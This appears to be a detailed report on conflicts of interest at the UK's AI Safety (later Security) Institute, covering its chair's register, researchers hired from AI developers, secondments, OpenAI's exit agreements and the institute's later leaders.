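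The formal reply came out on 2 May 2024, three months after the report, although governments aim to answer Lords committees within two. Donelan (2024) answered the recommendation on conflicts together with six other findings and recommendations, most of them about competition and regulatory capture. She agreed that it was important to "guard against any conflicts of interest", and pointed out that researchers joining the institute had to declare theirs under a process agreed by the permanent secretary. She did not promise to publish the types of mitigation or to confirm their completion within six months, but she did not reject either idea or give a reason against it.

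The peers had asked what the government would tell the public about people in prominent posts, but Donelan's reply described the declarations junior staff had to make to the department. In one sense, a good internal process matters more than publicity, because publishing a conflict does not manage it. The committee had already accepted that DSIT took the process seriously. It complained that outsiders could not see the results, and Donelan's reply did not change that.

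In her answer, published the same day, Stowell (2024) was disappointed that the government had not publicly committed to stronger governance measures against regulatory capture. She thought these measures needed to "go beyond declaring interests", and that even an unfounded perception that policymakers and technology leaders were too close could do lasting damage to public trust. She did not repeat the request for a statement within six months, so Donelan never had to say whether she accepted it.

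On 16 May Donelan wrote back that the government had brought technical expertise in-house "without compromising our impartiality", though she gave no evidence of that impartiality. In-house expertise does help impartiality in one way, because a department with its own experts depends less on what companies tell it, and the committee had identified a lack of expertise as one cause of capture. But she also wrote that the institute's researchers and engineers had experience from leading AI companies. Hiring such people also brings in the loyalties, and possibly the shares, that the peers were worried about.

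Her other argument was that the institute is not a regulator and would not determine regulation. That limits the harm a biased tester could do, but less than she implied, because she wrote in the same letter that she expected the institute to provide "foundational insights" for the government's approach to AI.

The committee published Donelan's letter on 23 May, the day after the prime minister called a general election. Labour won it in July, and the question passed to new ministers.

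### The register of October 2024

DSIT first published Hogarth's register of interests on 18 October 2024, when his 18-month first term as chair had less than eight weeks left. Eight days earlier, DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request had partly answered questions about the declarations of Matt Clifford and another investor, Saul Klein. DSIT gave no reason for publishing the register when it did. The end of the sales, the change of government, the committee's pressure and the information request are all possible explanations.

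DSIT published the register under the 2019 code of conduct for board members of public bodies, which was in force throughout Hogarth's time as chair. In her 2023 letter, Munby had relied on DSIT's own conflicts policy and not mentioned the code. Perhaps DSIT did not at first think a code for public bodies applied to the head of a new taskforce inside a department. If the code did apply, it required the disclosure even without a request from the committee, and DSIT was more than a year late.

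The table compares the committee's requests with DSIT's February 2025 version of the register. The only change DSIT recorded between October and February reflected Hogarth's reappointment, so the first version was probably much the same.

| What the committee asked for | What DSIT published |
|---|---|
| High-level information on the types of mitigation | The main types, including sales and recusals, and the names of the four companies in scope |
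| A public statement within six months that the mitigations were complete | A statement that three of the four holdings had been sold, with no dates, first published after 16 months |
| The same openness for other high-profile roles in AI | Registers for individual appointees, with no general deadline |

DSIT went beyond the committee's first request by naming companies, which the peers had not asked it to do. It was ten months late on the second request, and it did not say that everything was complete, because the arrangement for Hogarth's Stability AI shares was unexplained. Some mitigations can never be complete in the way the committee imagined. A recusal, for example, lasts as long as the job does, so a department can confirm only that the official has kept to it. Munby had repeated the government's promise of regular checks on Hogarth's interests, but DSIT's register did not include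 the results of any such check.

Some of the entries are also less informative than they look. DSIT entered "None declared" under Hogarth's previous employment, although he had founded and run Songkick, a live music company. Presumably nobody thought Songkick was relevant to AI safety, and that was probably correct. But a reader cannot tell from "None declared" whether there was nothing to declare or someone had decided that a past job was irrelevant.

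### The Lords debate

Stowell wrote to Munby once more on 29 October, 11 days after the register appeared. The inquiry closed on 21 November. UK Parliament's *Large language models* (2023) lists the inquiry's letters and reports, including three letters from Stowell to Munby and only one in return, the refusal of October 2023. Munby may have answered the others in person or in private.

The Lords debated the committee's report on the day the inquiry closed. According to Hansard's official transcript, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), Stowell was pleased that DSIT had published the conflicts of interest of "key senior figures". She said this kind of transparency was much needed and set "a really good example to everyone else". She did not mention how long publication had taken or ask for a deadline for future appointees.

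Stowell's praise deserves some weight because she had pursued the matter for more than a year and had heard Munby's private explanation. But she also warned about regulatory capture when she gave it, and in May she had told Donelan that declarations alone would not prevent capture. Baroness Wheatcroft, another member of the committee, listed avoiding capture among the report's most important recommendations. Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied for the government at length on copyright, computing power and regulation, but did not address Stowell's remarks on conflicts or capture.

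Vallance did confirm that the government intended to put the institute on a statutory footing. Baroness Healy, also a member of the committee, welcomed a plan by the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, to make it a public body separate from DSIT. Kyle expected this to give it "a level of independence". Such a body would normally have its own board, and the code that DSIT applied to Hogarth only in 2024 would clearly have covered the board's members from their first day. The institute was still part of a department when the government moved it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026.

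## Researchers hired from the developers: declarations and secondments, 2023 to 2026

The institute's researchers test models full-time, but the government has published much less about their interests than about those of Ian Hogarth, the part-time chair. In April 2024 Donelan told the Lords that the institute had hired 30 technical experts and that its technical team had 168 years of experience in frontier AI. If both figures describe the same people, they averaged five or six years each, long enough to earn a full grant of equity at a developer. But the total may include years at universities and non-profits, which don't grant equity.

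In May 2026 job adverts, the AI Security Institute told applicants that their colleagues would include alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, but did not say how many came from each.

### Three recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI. By January 2025 she was the institute's chief technology officer, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). She gave up that full-time post at the end of September 2026 and became vice-chair, as the Cabinet Office had announced a week earlier.

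Geoffrey Irving explained in *Why I joined AISI* that he led the Reflection Team at OpenAI and the Scalable Alignment Team at DeepMind before taking his first government job. He became the institute's chief scientist. Adverts from May 2026 still named him as an adviser to one of its research teams, but by November the AI Security Institute's careers page listed him as a former chief scientist. He is now chief scientist of Resolution, a research organisation he co-founded to work on how to make superintelligence (AI systems far more capable than people) behave as intended. When an interviewer for the podcast 80,000 Hours described his time at the institute as advising government, Irving corrected him: "I was part of the government." This suggests that he was a member of staff rather than an outside adviser, and so came under the civil service rules, which do not normally lead to a published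 declaration.

Pawan Mudigonda was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, on the team behind AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models propose and improve computer programs. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute named him one of its two research directors. The other, Chris Summerfield, leads a laboratory at the University of Oxford.

These careers give an idea of how much influence a former developer employee can have at the institute, though an outsider cannot learn from them what the three owned when they joined. Irving recalls in *Reflections on AISI* that the institute started a Safety Case Team soon after he arrived and later split it into several teams. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Someone who helps decide what counts as good evidence affects how the institute judges every developer, so recusal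 from one company's tests would have covered only a small part of such a job.

### What a recruit has to declare

DSIT's ordinary conflicts policy covered all appointments, as Munby had told the Lords. In her reply of May 2024, Donelan added that everyone joining the institute's Research Unit had to declare any conflicts, and that the institute then mitigated them under a process the permanent secretary had agreed.

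She did not mention shares, including whether recruits had to sell any or whether someone with a stake in a developer had to keep away from tests of its models.

If the institute follows the Cabinet Office's guidance, the recruit's line manager usually decides how to handle a conflict of interest. This is a lighter check than Munby's own review of Hogarth's investments. For researchers, she had only agreed a process for other people to apply, and Donelan did not say who they were. A researcher's manager may also have come from a developer and may own shares in the same company. Hard cases are meant to go to the permanent secretary, but that depends on the manager recognising them.

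The wording of the declaration form also matters. Donelan wrote that recruits declare "conflicts", while the Cabinet Office asks for relevant interests in its guidance. A researcher who owns units in her old company but expects to test only its rivals might honestly believe that she has no conflict. If she has to list all her equity in AI companies, her manager can judge instead. The Cabinet Office already sets minimum categories for senior civil servants, with separate ones for private shareholdings and previous employment, and the *Register of interests for the Departmental Board in 2024/25* uses them. The form for the institute's researchers does not appear to be public.

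There is no public rule that researchers must sell their equity, or public statement that they may keep it. Managers most likely decide case by case. A strict rule would put off some recruits, and the institute already finds hiring difficult. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that staff below the senior leaders earn at most £145,000 a year, and that many gave up pay packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. Having to sell their equity would add to that financial loss.

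Recusal also deprives the institute of inside knowledge about developers that would be hard to replace, even if its collaborations with them give it the "privileged access to their development approaches" that it claims on its website. According to The Star, the institute's researchers receive no information about how developers train the leading models. A manager might reasonably let a recused researcher advise on how to design a test while someone else runs it and reports the result. Nothing public shows whether the institute does this.

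Donelan's description has become less adequate as the institute's work has grown. When her reply came out, Computer Weekly's *Lords say government must ‘go beyond’ current approach to LLMs* cited a Politico report that the institute had not yet been able to do much testing of new models before release. By January 2025, TIME reported, it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch. The institute has been part of the Cabinet Office since July 2026, so the process Donelan described belongs to its former department. The Cabinet Office does not appear to have said whether it kept that process.

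### Job adverts, information requests and registers

The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an open call for researchers and engineers, did not mention shares or conflicts of interest in August 2026, though it linked to the Civil Service Code. It covered criminal record checks, security clearance, nationality, the use of AI in applications and a government database of people dismissed for fraud. The careers page is similar. In June the institute advertised for someone to lead it jointly with the director and deal directly with developers. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert, as a jobs site reposted it, called for the "independence required of a public institution" but set no condition on the candidate's finances.

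These omissions do not prove much, because the guidance calls for a declaration only before the job offer, and the institute may explain its rules to candidates then. But a researcher at a private developer would want to know before applying whether she would have to sell her shares. The institute does advertise other conditions that rule people out, such as British nationality for some posts on chemical and biological risks, so it would probably also advertise a requirement that every recruit sell. The adverts are therefore weak evidence against a general rule on sales. They are little help in judging whether managers ask particular people to sell.

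Information requests and parliamentary answers have revealed little. The request that DSIT partly answered in October 2024 concerned advisers, and the closest parliamentary answer appears to be one Chris Bryant gave about broadband. A request for totals would be more likely to succeed than one for a single researcher's declaration, which would probably fail because departments usually withhold personal data about junior officials.

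The registers on the DSIT website covered board and committee members and direct ministerial appointees, but had no section for ordinary staff. The department could choose to publish more, however. In May 2026 its Sovereign AI unit, which supports British AI companies, published *Conflicts of Interest Declaration and Appointment Process of Suzanne Ashman* (2026). Less is usually published about civil servants than about ministers' appointees, but the unit published this declaration even though Ashman had become its managing partner as a civil servant, after a recruitment process in which ministers took no part.

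An investment unit has a particular need for openness because it may put public money into companies its staff know, and Ashman's post is far more senior than a typical tester's. Her case is therefore a poor argument for publishing the savings of every research engineer. It better supports publishing something about the research directors and the chief scientist, who also hold senior posts and whose decisions affect the developers.

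### Competing-interest statements in research papers

A researcher's shareholding could also become public through an academic paper. Many journals ask authors to declare competing interests, which usually include shares in a company that the results might affect, and print the declarations with the article. The institute's researchers publish in such journals. For example, their large study of how well chatbots can change people's political views appeared in *Science* in December 2025.

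Anyone who reads the finding can see these statements, which is an advantage over a civil service declaration. If a researcher owned shares in a company whose chatbot performed well in their study of persuasion, readers could take that into account.

But a competing-interests statement covers only the paper's authors and, usually, only interests that they or the journal think relevant. "No competing interests" may mean that an author owns no shares in developers, or that the author thought a small holding did not matter. Papers posted online without going through a journal need not include a statement. TIME also reported that the institute often keeps its test results private for reasons of security and intellectual property, so the tests most likely to affect a developer's launch may never lead to a paper. Even someone who read every statement could not work out how many staff own equity.

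### Secondees from companies

The institute's careers page and adverts mention that benefits may differ for people who join on secondment, but do not give the number of secondees or name their home employers. No secondment agreement between the institute and a developer appears to be public.

Secondees normally stay on their employer's payroll, so someone on loan from a developer has a conflict that a permanent recruit does not. If the company in the first invented example had lent its researcher to the institute for a year, another 5,000 of her units would probably have vested while she was there, worth £250,000 at the later price of £50. Selling everything on her first day would not remove the conflict, because she would keep receiving more. The company would also decide her next promotion.

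An engineer seconded from a developer could still be useful to the institute, for example by helping it connect its testing tools to the company's systems. A sensible agreement would limit the secondee to that sort of work, keep them away from rivals' models, and leave permanent staff to judge the results.

The public record does not appear to name anyone whom OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind has lent to the institute. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, since neither side would have to announce a secondment. Other technology companies have lent staff to the wider department, DSIT. Shone (2026), in *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute*, reported that Faculty, the AI company in which Hogarth had sold his stake, had placed an employee in DSIT, but did not say that the employee worked at the institute.

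### Secondees from universities and non-profits

A university does not sell frontier models, so an academic on secondment has no employer with a commercial interest in the test results. The Institute for Government, a think tank, notes that such secondments can be as short as three months and can let a visiting researcher concentrate on one piece of work. Academics may still have private interests, such as consulting fees or research money from a developer, and need to declare them like anyone else. Summerfield's Oxford laboratory is an ordinary outside tie for an academic, but the AI Safety Institute's website does not explain on what terms he divides his time.

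Non-profits vary more, because some depend on donors with large interests in technology. Shone reported that the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank and consultancy, seconded a man to DSIT for 11 months. He later wrote on LinkedIn that he had played a key role in drafting the government's plan for AI.

Shone also reported that a civil servant who had led the government's AI programme left for an outside organisation, then returned to her old job on secondment from the Tony Blair Institute. The official, Laura Gilbert, told openDemocracy (2026) that she was on secondment from the Ellison Institute of Technology, a research organisation founded by Larry Ellison of the software company Oracle, and that she had returned to hand over her team. She moved to the Tony Blair Institute after four months. Shone saw a potential loophole in the rules on leaving government. A returning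 secondee works beside her old contacts every day, although a short handover by the person who built a team is easy to defend.

Neither case concerned the AI Security Institute. The loophole would matter more there, because a tester could join a developer and then return on secondment from that developer, with access to its rivals' unreleased models.

The AI Security Institute could easily publish where its secondees come from. In answer to an information request, the ONS, the national statistics office, disclosed that it had received three secondees since July 2024, from NHS England, the Ellison Institute of Technology and New Zealand's statistics agency. It gave the start and end dates of each secondment without naming the secondees. The one from the Ellison Institute was to last two years. A similar answer from the AI Security Institute would show whether any developer has lent it staff.

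### Figures that the government has not published

The government has not published how many of the institute's staff own equity in a developer, or how many sold some because of their job. It also has not published how often managers have recused staff from a test, or whether anyone has checked that recused staff stayed away. Without these figures, an outsider cannot tell whether two staff own a few thousand pounds' worth of shares or 30 own millions of pounds' worth.

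The department could publish totals without revealing anyone's savings. An invented entry might read: "Of 110 technical staff, 14 declared equity in a developer on joining, nine have since sold it, and the other five do not work on that developer's models." The department could leave out company names if so few people came from one company that colleagues could guess who they were. Compiling the totals would also be useful inside government, because whoever added up the declarations might notice that a whole team had worked at the same company.

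### Whether the institute frees researchers from industry's conflicts

In January 2025, TIME called the institute a place where researchers can work on AI safety "away from the conflicts of interest they’d face in industry".

TIME's view is largely right about a researcher's current job. A safety tester at a developer depends on that company for salary, promotion and unvested equity, and a bad test result can delay a product her colleagues have spent a year building. At the institute, her salary does not depend on the launch, and her manager has no sales target. People who accept a large pay cut to do this work probably also care about it.

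However, a pay cut does not remove equity that has already vested. Whether the move frees a recruit from that interest depends on what her manager does about it, and no public record shows what any researcher's manager did.

The institute's position also limits the freedom that TIME described. The article reported that officials thought it far more important to keep the developers friendly than to antagonise them and risk losing access to models. Irving told TIME that this kind of relationship was hard to avoid in a purely voluntary system. Some teams also work closely with the companies. According to the May 2026 adverts, the Model Transparency team helps developers' safety staff improve their methods for testing alignment. Such work can make models safer, and it also brings testers into regular contact with people who could later hire them.

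Under the access arrangements, the developers agreed not to keep logs of the institute's tests on their servers and not to require individual testers to identify themselves. A tester who finds something damaging should therefore have less reason to fear that the company will hold it against her if she later applies for a job there. The protection is weaker for teams that work with the developers' staff under their own names.

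There is also some evidence that former developer employees can be hard on the industry. While Leung and Irving held senior posts, British and American testers jointly reported that users could routinely get around the safeguards on a version of Anthropic's Claude. Irving has since told 80,000 Hours that the developers' approach to aligning much more capable systems looks "very dicey", and that they should slow down now. He was including his two former employers as well as Anthropic. He had left government by then, so the interview is better evidence of his opinions than of how he handled any particular test.

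The Star reported that some staff call their time at the institute a "tour of duty", which suggests that they expect to leave. Not all of them go to developers. Irving went to Resolution, which its founders describe as a non-profit. Resolution says it also drew researchers from the institute's alignment team. Tom Reed, who interviewed Irving for 80,000 Hours, had worked on pre-release testing at the institute before moving to a think tank. But people who take part in interviews about AI safety are hardly a representative sample of those who leave.

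The published conditions for senior officials who leave for companies are not designed for staff who test AI models. DSIT (2026) listed four departures between January and March 2026, none identified as from the institute. All four officials started their new jobs within three weeks of leaving. The conditions barred them from lobbying the government for one or two years and from using privileged information. Until they left, they also had to stay out of commercial discussions that might involve their future employer. A safety test may not count as a commercial discussion, so if the institute used the same wording, a researcher who had accepted a job at a developer could keep testing its next model until her last day, unless her manager moved her to other work.

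## May 2024: OpenAI's exit agreements and the former employees who test its models

A researcher who sold all her shares before joining the institute may still have legal duties to her former employer. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper, a journalist at the American news site Vox, revealed the terms of the exit agreement that OpenAI gave departing employees to sign, which she had seen. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, she wrote that the agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging its existence broke it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

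Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, refused to sign the exit agreement. The newsletter writer thezvi reproduced his account in *OpenAI #8*. Kokotajlo understood from the paperwork that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days, and he and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more.

In at least two tender offers, OpenAI also capped sales by former staff at $2 million each, while current employees could sell $10 million, according to a CNBC report that thezvi quotes. Its documents allowed it to buy out a former employee at "fair market value" whenever it chose. Staff had told the US tax authority that their grants had a fair market value of $0, so some feared that OpenAI could take their units for nothing. The company said it had never done so. A tester who held such units would still have depended on OpenAI's goodwill, even if she had never signed an exit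 agreement.

### OpenAI withdraws the threat

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised on 18 May. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He also wrote that he had not known about the provision. His statement appears in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. On 22 May, Vox published leaked documents that, according to Gizmodo, Altman and other senior executives had signed. He may have signed them without reading them closely. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, told a court that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew of the company's practices.

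On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed the exit agreement. It said it would remove the nondisparagement clause from its exit paperwork and release former employees from it "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that a majority of past employees were released.

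The messages also differed in wording. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received one that released him from the non-disparagement clause. William Saunders, another former employee, quoted one in which the company said only that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". That wording left the obligation in place, so OpenAI could later decide to enforce it, perhaps after a former employee published an unfavourable test result.

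OpenAI had released Schlatter from his promise not to criticise it, but apparently not from his promise to keep the agreement secret, so he did not think he could announce his release. He asked the company for permission, which it gave. Others may have stayed silent because of the same secrecy promise.

### The forum post

On 30 May, aysja (2024) estimated in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that over 500 people might have signed the exit agreements. The post appeared on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. It drew on an incomplete list of former OpenAI staff, at least 12 of whom were then working on AI policy and six on safety evaluations. Aysja named nine in leading positions, including two at the British institute: Geoffrey Irving, then a research director, and Jade Leung, then chief technology officer. Another was Paul Christiano, head of safety at the American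 AI Safety Institute.

Aysja argued that it is hard to trust people to evaluate AI effectively while they are legally bound not to share critical evaluations of a leading developer. The secrecy made this worse, because outsiders could not tell whether a tester who did not criticize OpenAI approved of its work or had promised to keep quiet.

The "canaries" of the title come from a trick that some internet companies use. A company states on its website that it has never received a secret government demand for customers' data, and deletes the statement if it receives one. Aysja asked former OpenAI employees to say publicly if they were free to speak. The more of them did, the more noticeable the others' silence would be.

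The figure of 500 is an estimate of how many people might have signed, and aysja had no count of signatures. Job history is an unreliable guide to who signed. Of the nine named leaders, three, including Irving, replied that they had never signed, and a fourth had signed but said they had recently been released. People who are free to speak are more likely to answer, so these replies don't show that a third of all former staff never signed.

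Aysja also doubted that OpenAI had written to everyone, since only five people had publicly reported being released by the time of a later edit. Piper replied in the comments that she was confident the company had withdrawn the contract widely. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, except where the promise was mutual. Earlier signatories did not reliably receive it, but OpenAI released those who asked. About half a dozen former employees she had interviewed before the withdrawal later told her they had been released. Her evidence is better than a count of public announcements, though it probably overrepresents people willing to talk to a journalist.

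### Irving and Leung

Irving wrote that he was not under any non-disparagement agreement and never had been. He had left OpenAI before his "cliff", the date on which an employee's first equity vests, and so had never had vested equity in the company. (OpenAI's cliff was most recently six months, until the company told staff in December 2025 that it would abolish it, as Nusca (2025), in *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*, reported.)

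Leaving before the cliff would not by itself have ruled out an agreement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed shortly before his own cliff, says the company offered him equity worth close to $1 million if he signed its exit documents. Irving's explicit denial is therefore the more important part of his answer, and it is credible because OpenAI could easily have contradicted it. He had also publicly criticised OpenAI in November 2023, when its board briefly removed Altman. A former colleague cited this as a sign that he was free to speak, but another commenter pointed out that someone under such an agreement might say only as much as he could get away with.

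Irving's one continuing obligation was a time-limited non-solicitation clause with Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. He called the clause "way more normal" and did not say how long it lasted. Such clauses usually stop people who leave a company from recruiting former colleagues or taking customers. This one might have kept him from approaching people at DeepMind about jobs at the institute, but it would not normally limit what he could report about a DeepMind model. His statement about equity covered only OpenAI, so it does not show whether he held Alphabet shares.

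Leung does not appear to have said publicly whether she signed an agreement or whether OpenAI released her. Piper guessed that OpenAI had released everyone still on aysja's list who had signed, but she did not know whether they had signed.

On the prediction site Manifold, a user called Garrett Baker asked traders to bet, for each of the nine, on whether he would learn by the end of 2024 that they were free of any such agreement. Irving's entry resolved as "yes". Traders last put Leung's at 6%, and in December Baker still had no news of her. The 6% was a forecast of whether Baker would get evidence in time, not of whether she was free to speak.

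### Whether the promise could affect official work

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, objected that aysja had misread the contract. He called the agreements highly inappropriate but said he would be surprised if people in these posts had felt very constrained in their official duties. He argued that officials already avoid disparaging companies in public because they do not want to look partisan. Hilton disclosed that he had a financial interest in OpenAI and had until recently been under such an agreement.

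The disagreement was partly about a clause in which employees promised not to "interfere with OpenAI's relationship" with its staff, founders, suppliers and investors, among others. Aysja took this to cover almost anything that might make the company less valuable, which would include many regulations and some test results. Hilton thought it was meant only to stop departing employees from stealing OpenAI's business relationships. His reading seems more natural, because the clause lists relationships that someone leaving could take to a competitor. On 1 June, Aysja added a note saying that Hilton might be right.

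The non-disparagement clause is harder to dismiss. According to excerpts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, it covered disparaging statements to "any third party", which would include a government department, if they were "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A tester who reports that a safeguard fails is trying to inform her colleagues, so a court would probably not count the report as disparagement. But a signatory who broke the agreement was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". A tester who had signed might therefore describe a serious failure as "limited" without anyone noticing.

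Hilton also wrote that several of these jobs required people to give up or donate their equity. He did not say which ones, and no such rule is public for the institute's researchers. A tester who has followed such a rule has no shares left to lose, but she could still be liable for damages.

Another commenter thought it hardly mattered whether the agreement had influenced an official, because outsiders would be unwise to take her word that it hadn't, even if she was telling the truth. Someone else replied that calling it a serious breach of trust required positive evidence, such as a bland statement about OpenAI from an official who turned out to know of something worse. That standard is fair for accusing a named person, but too high for a department deciding whom to assign to a test, because the department can avoid the problem without accusing anyone.

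Beth Barnes of METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, signed the agreement and later sold her OpenAI equity. She said that lawyers had told her the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, and that the money never affected her decisions. But she said that signing probably had some effect, because she wanted a reputation for keeping her word so that companies would trust her with confidential information. She thought that ordinary confidentiality agreements and developers' informal power did more to discourage criticism, since developers can be less willing to work with a critic.

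Confidentiality agreements are far more common than non-disparagement clauses and remain in force after a release like Schlatter's. They can restrict a tester whether or not she owns shares in a developer. She might, for example, know from her old job that a developer's filter works badly in Welsh, but she may not be free to tell her new colleagues. If she suggests testing in Welsh, she is arguably using a trade secret. If she doesn't, the institute may miss a flaw she knows about.

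In an open letter on 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies asked developers to drop non-disparagement agreements that covered concerns about risk, and to let staff report such concerns anonymously to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. The institute would fit the description of that organisation. They also asked companies not to punish staff who publicly disclosed confidential information after other routes had failed. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI objected that such disclosures could be dangerous and that product teams would stop including safety staff in sensitive discussions. His objection applies less strongly to confidential reports to a government body.

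### Whether a recruit would have to declare the contract

An ordinary declaration of shareholdings could easily miss an exit agreement. A recruit who had sold her OpenAI units would have no shares to list. She would name OpenAI under previous employment, but her manager would not learn from that entry what she had promised the company.

The Cabinet Office's guidance tells civil servants to declare any interest that others might reasonably see as relevant to their responsibilities, though it does not specifically list contracts with a former employer. A lifelong promise not to disparage a company qualifies if the official tests that company's models, so the rules probably require a declaration. However, the current text dates from November 2024, and the wording six months earlier may have been different.

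The agreement also forbade the recruit to disclose its terms to "any other person directly or indirectly". Telling her manager would break the contract and, before 23 May 2024, risk her equity, but keeping quiet would break the government's rules. A court might well refuse to punish a confidential declaration to a public employer, but she would bear the risk. She could also ask OpenAI for permission, as Schlatter did, though this would alert the company that one of its former employees was about to join the institute.

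The institute could ask every recruit whether any agreement limits what they may say or do about an AI developer, and accept "I cannot answer" as a reply. That answer would not reveal the terms, but it would let a manager keep the recruit away from tests of her former employer's models. A better remedy is for the developer to release the recruit in writing before her first day, including from the duty to keep the agreement secret. According to Piper, OpenAI released former staff who asked, and a developer would find it harder to refuse a government department than a single former employee.

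## 2025 and 2026: what was published about the institute's later leaders

By November 2026 the institute's director had invested in more than a hundred start-ups, and its vice-chair had worked at OpenAI. The chair's last published term had ended eleven months earlier. Only the chair appears to have had a published register of interests for his work at the institute, and DSIT had not updated it since February 2025.

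### Jade Leung

Leung worked at OpenAI from 2021 until she moved to the institute in October 2023, according to UKTN's *Former OpenAI lead named AI advisor to Prime Minister* (2025). Someone who stays that long would normally have earned part of an equity grant. No public record shows whether OpenAI gave her equity or whether she kept any.

Jade Leung became the prime minister's adviser on AI on 15 August 2025. She reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary, and split her time between Number 10 and the institute, according to the government's announcement, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). The post gave her influence well beyond testing. When she left it, ministers credited her with establishing AI Growth Zones, areas where the government encourages companies to build data centres. AI developers need a great deal of computing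 power, so a stake in one could be relevant to an adviser's work on data centres even if the adviser took no part in testing.

The government did not say what type of appointment Leung's was. *PM picks former OpenAI exec as new AI adviser* (Markson, 2025) reported that Leung replaced Matt Clifford. Clifford was a direct ministerial appointee with a published register. But Henry de Zoete advised Rishi Sunak on AI from 2023 to 2024 as a civil servant, according to *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026), so the job title does not show which type of appointment Leung had.

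There is some evidence that Leung remained a civil servant. In December 2025 an MP asked for a list of every direct ministerial appointment in DSIT, and Murray's list did not include her, though she could have been appointed through another department. In February 2026 the Cabinet Office minister Nick Thomas-Symonds was asked whether two other new advisers to the prime minister were special advisers, direct ministerial appointees, civil servants appointed by exception, or civil servants appointed by open competition. He confirmed that they were direct ministerial appointees (Parallel Parliament, *Hannah Bronwin*, 2026). Nobody appears to have asked the same question about Leung.

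When the Cabinet Office announced Leung's move to vice-chair in September 2026, it said she would also be security adviser to the new AI Taskforce and take a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University. It did not mention any other private interest or state the type of appointment. The 2023 press release on Hogarth's appointment had at least included two notes about his investments.

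If Leung is a direct ministerial appointee as vice-chair, the code that DSIT applied to Hogarth would require her to publicly declare any equity she still has in OpenAI. The Lords committee wanted the government to confirm within six months that a senior appointee's mitigations were complete. For Leung, that would be about the end of March 2027, so the Cabinet Office is not yet late. But if she has no such equity, it could say so publicly now, which would benefit her too.

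### Henry de Zoete

De Zoete co-founded Look After My Bills, a service that switched households to cheaper energy deals, and sold it in 2019. He has since invested in over a hundred start-ups, according to his official profile, *Henry De Zoete*. That figure is the total he has invested in, and some of the companies have probably failed or been sold. The profile does not name the start-ups or give the number that work on AI.

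He helped set up the institute while advising Sunak. In March 2026 he returned to government as a part-time adviser to DSIT on AI and investment, to attract investors and help British technology companies grow. Trendall asked the department about his hours, salary and grade, and whether it had advertised the post. DSIT did not provide these details but said it had followed the civil service recruitment rules.

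In August de Zoete became the institute's director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported that he replaced Adam Beaumont, an interim director who went back to the intelligence agency GCHQ. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Beaumont had taken over from Oliver Ilott, the founding director, when DSIT promoted Ilott to interim director general for AI. Both predecessors were officials, and de Zoete appears to be the first director known as a private investor.

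As director, he is almost certainly a civil servant, since both of his earlier jobs as an AI adviser were civil service roles and the institute is part of a government department. No declaration of his interests as director appears to be public, though he may well have declared every holding to the permanent secretary and agreed to sell some.

Even a small investment can create a conflict of interest for a director. Suppose he owns 0.5% of a start-up that sells software for monitoring AI agents, and its valuation rises from £10 million to £60 million after his institute publishes research in favour of closer monitoring. His stake rises from £50,000 to £300,000, so he needed to disclose it before he approved the publication.

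Recusal is also harder to manage with a hundred holdings than with four. The director may forget one, and the staff who arrange his meetings cannot help if only the permanent secretary has the list. Publishing the names would let both those staff and the public see them. DSIT named about 40 companies in Clifford's case, so the length of the list is a weak reason not to publish it.

From 2020 to 2024, De Zoete was a non-executive member of the Cabinet Office's board, a type of position that normally comes with a published register of interests. Under the rules, he was therefore expected to disclose more to the public as a board member than he is now as head of the institute.

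### Ian Hogarth's later terms

Hogarth's first term as chair ended on 11 December 2024, and DSIT reappointed him from the next day. It recorded the new term in two parts because the institute changed its name. According to the DSIT register, the second part ended on 9 December 2025. On 18 December, Murray listed the chairmanship among the appointments that had "now ended".

Yet Hogarth was probably still chair in November 2026, when the AI Security Institute's website listed him in that role. The website was out of date about which department the institute belonged to, but someone had revised its list of leaders since September, because it gave de Zoete and Leung their new titles. Hogarth would have been serving under a reappointment, but the government does not appear to have published its dates or terms.

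One possible explanation is that ministers changed the type of appointment. They normally use direct appointments for short jobs, and the government's *Updated Desk Note on Direct Ministerial Appointments* says longer ones should be "exceptionally rare" and specifically justified. By December 2025 Hogarth had served for two and a half years. Another is that DSIT renewed the appointment but did not update the page before the government broke up the department in July 2026.

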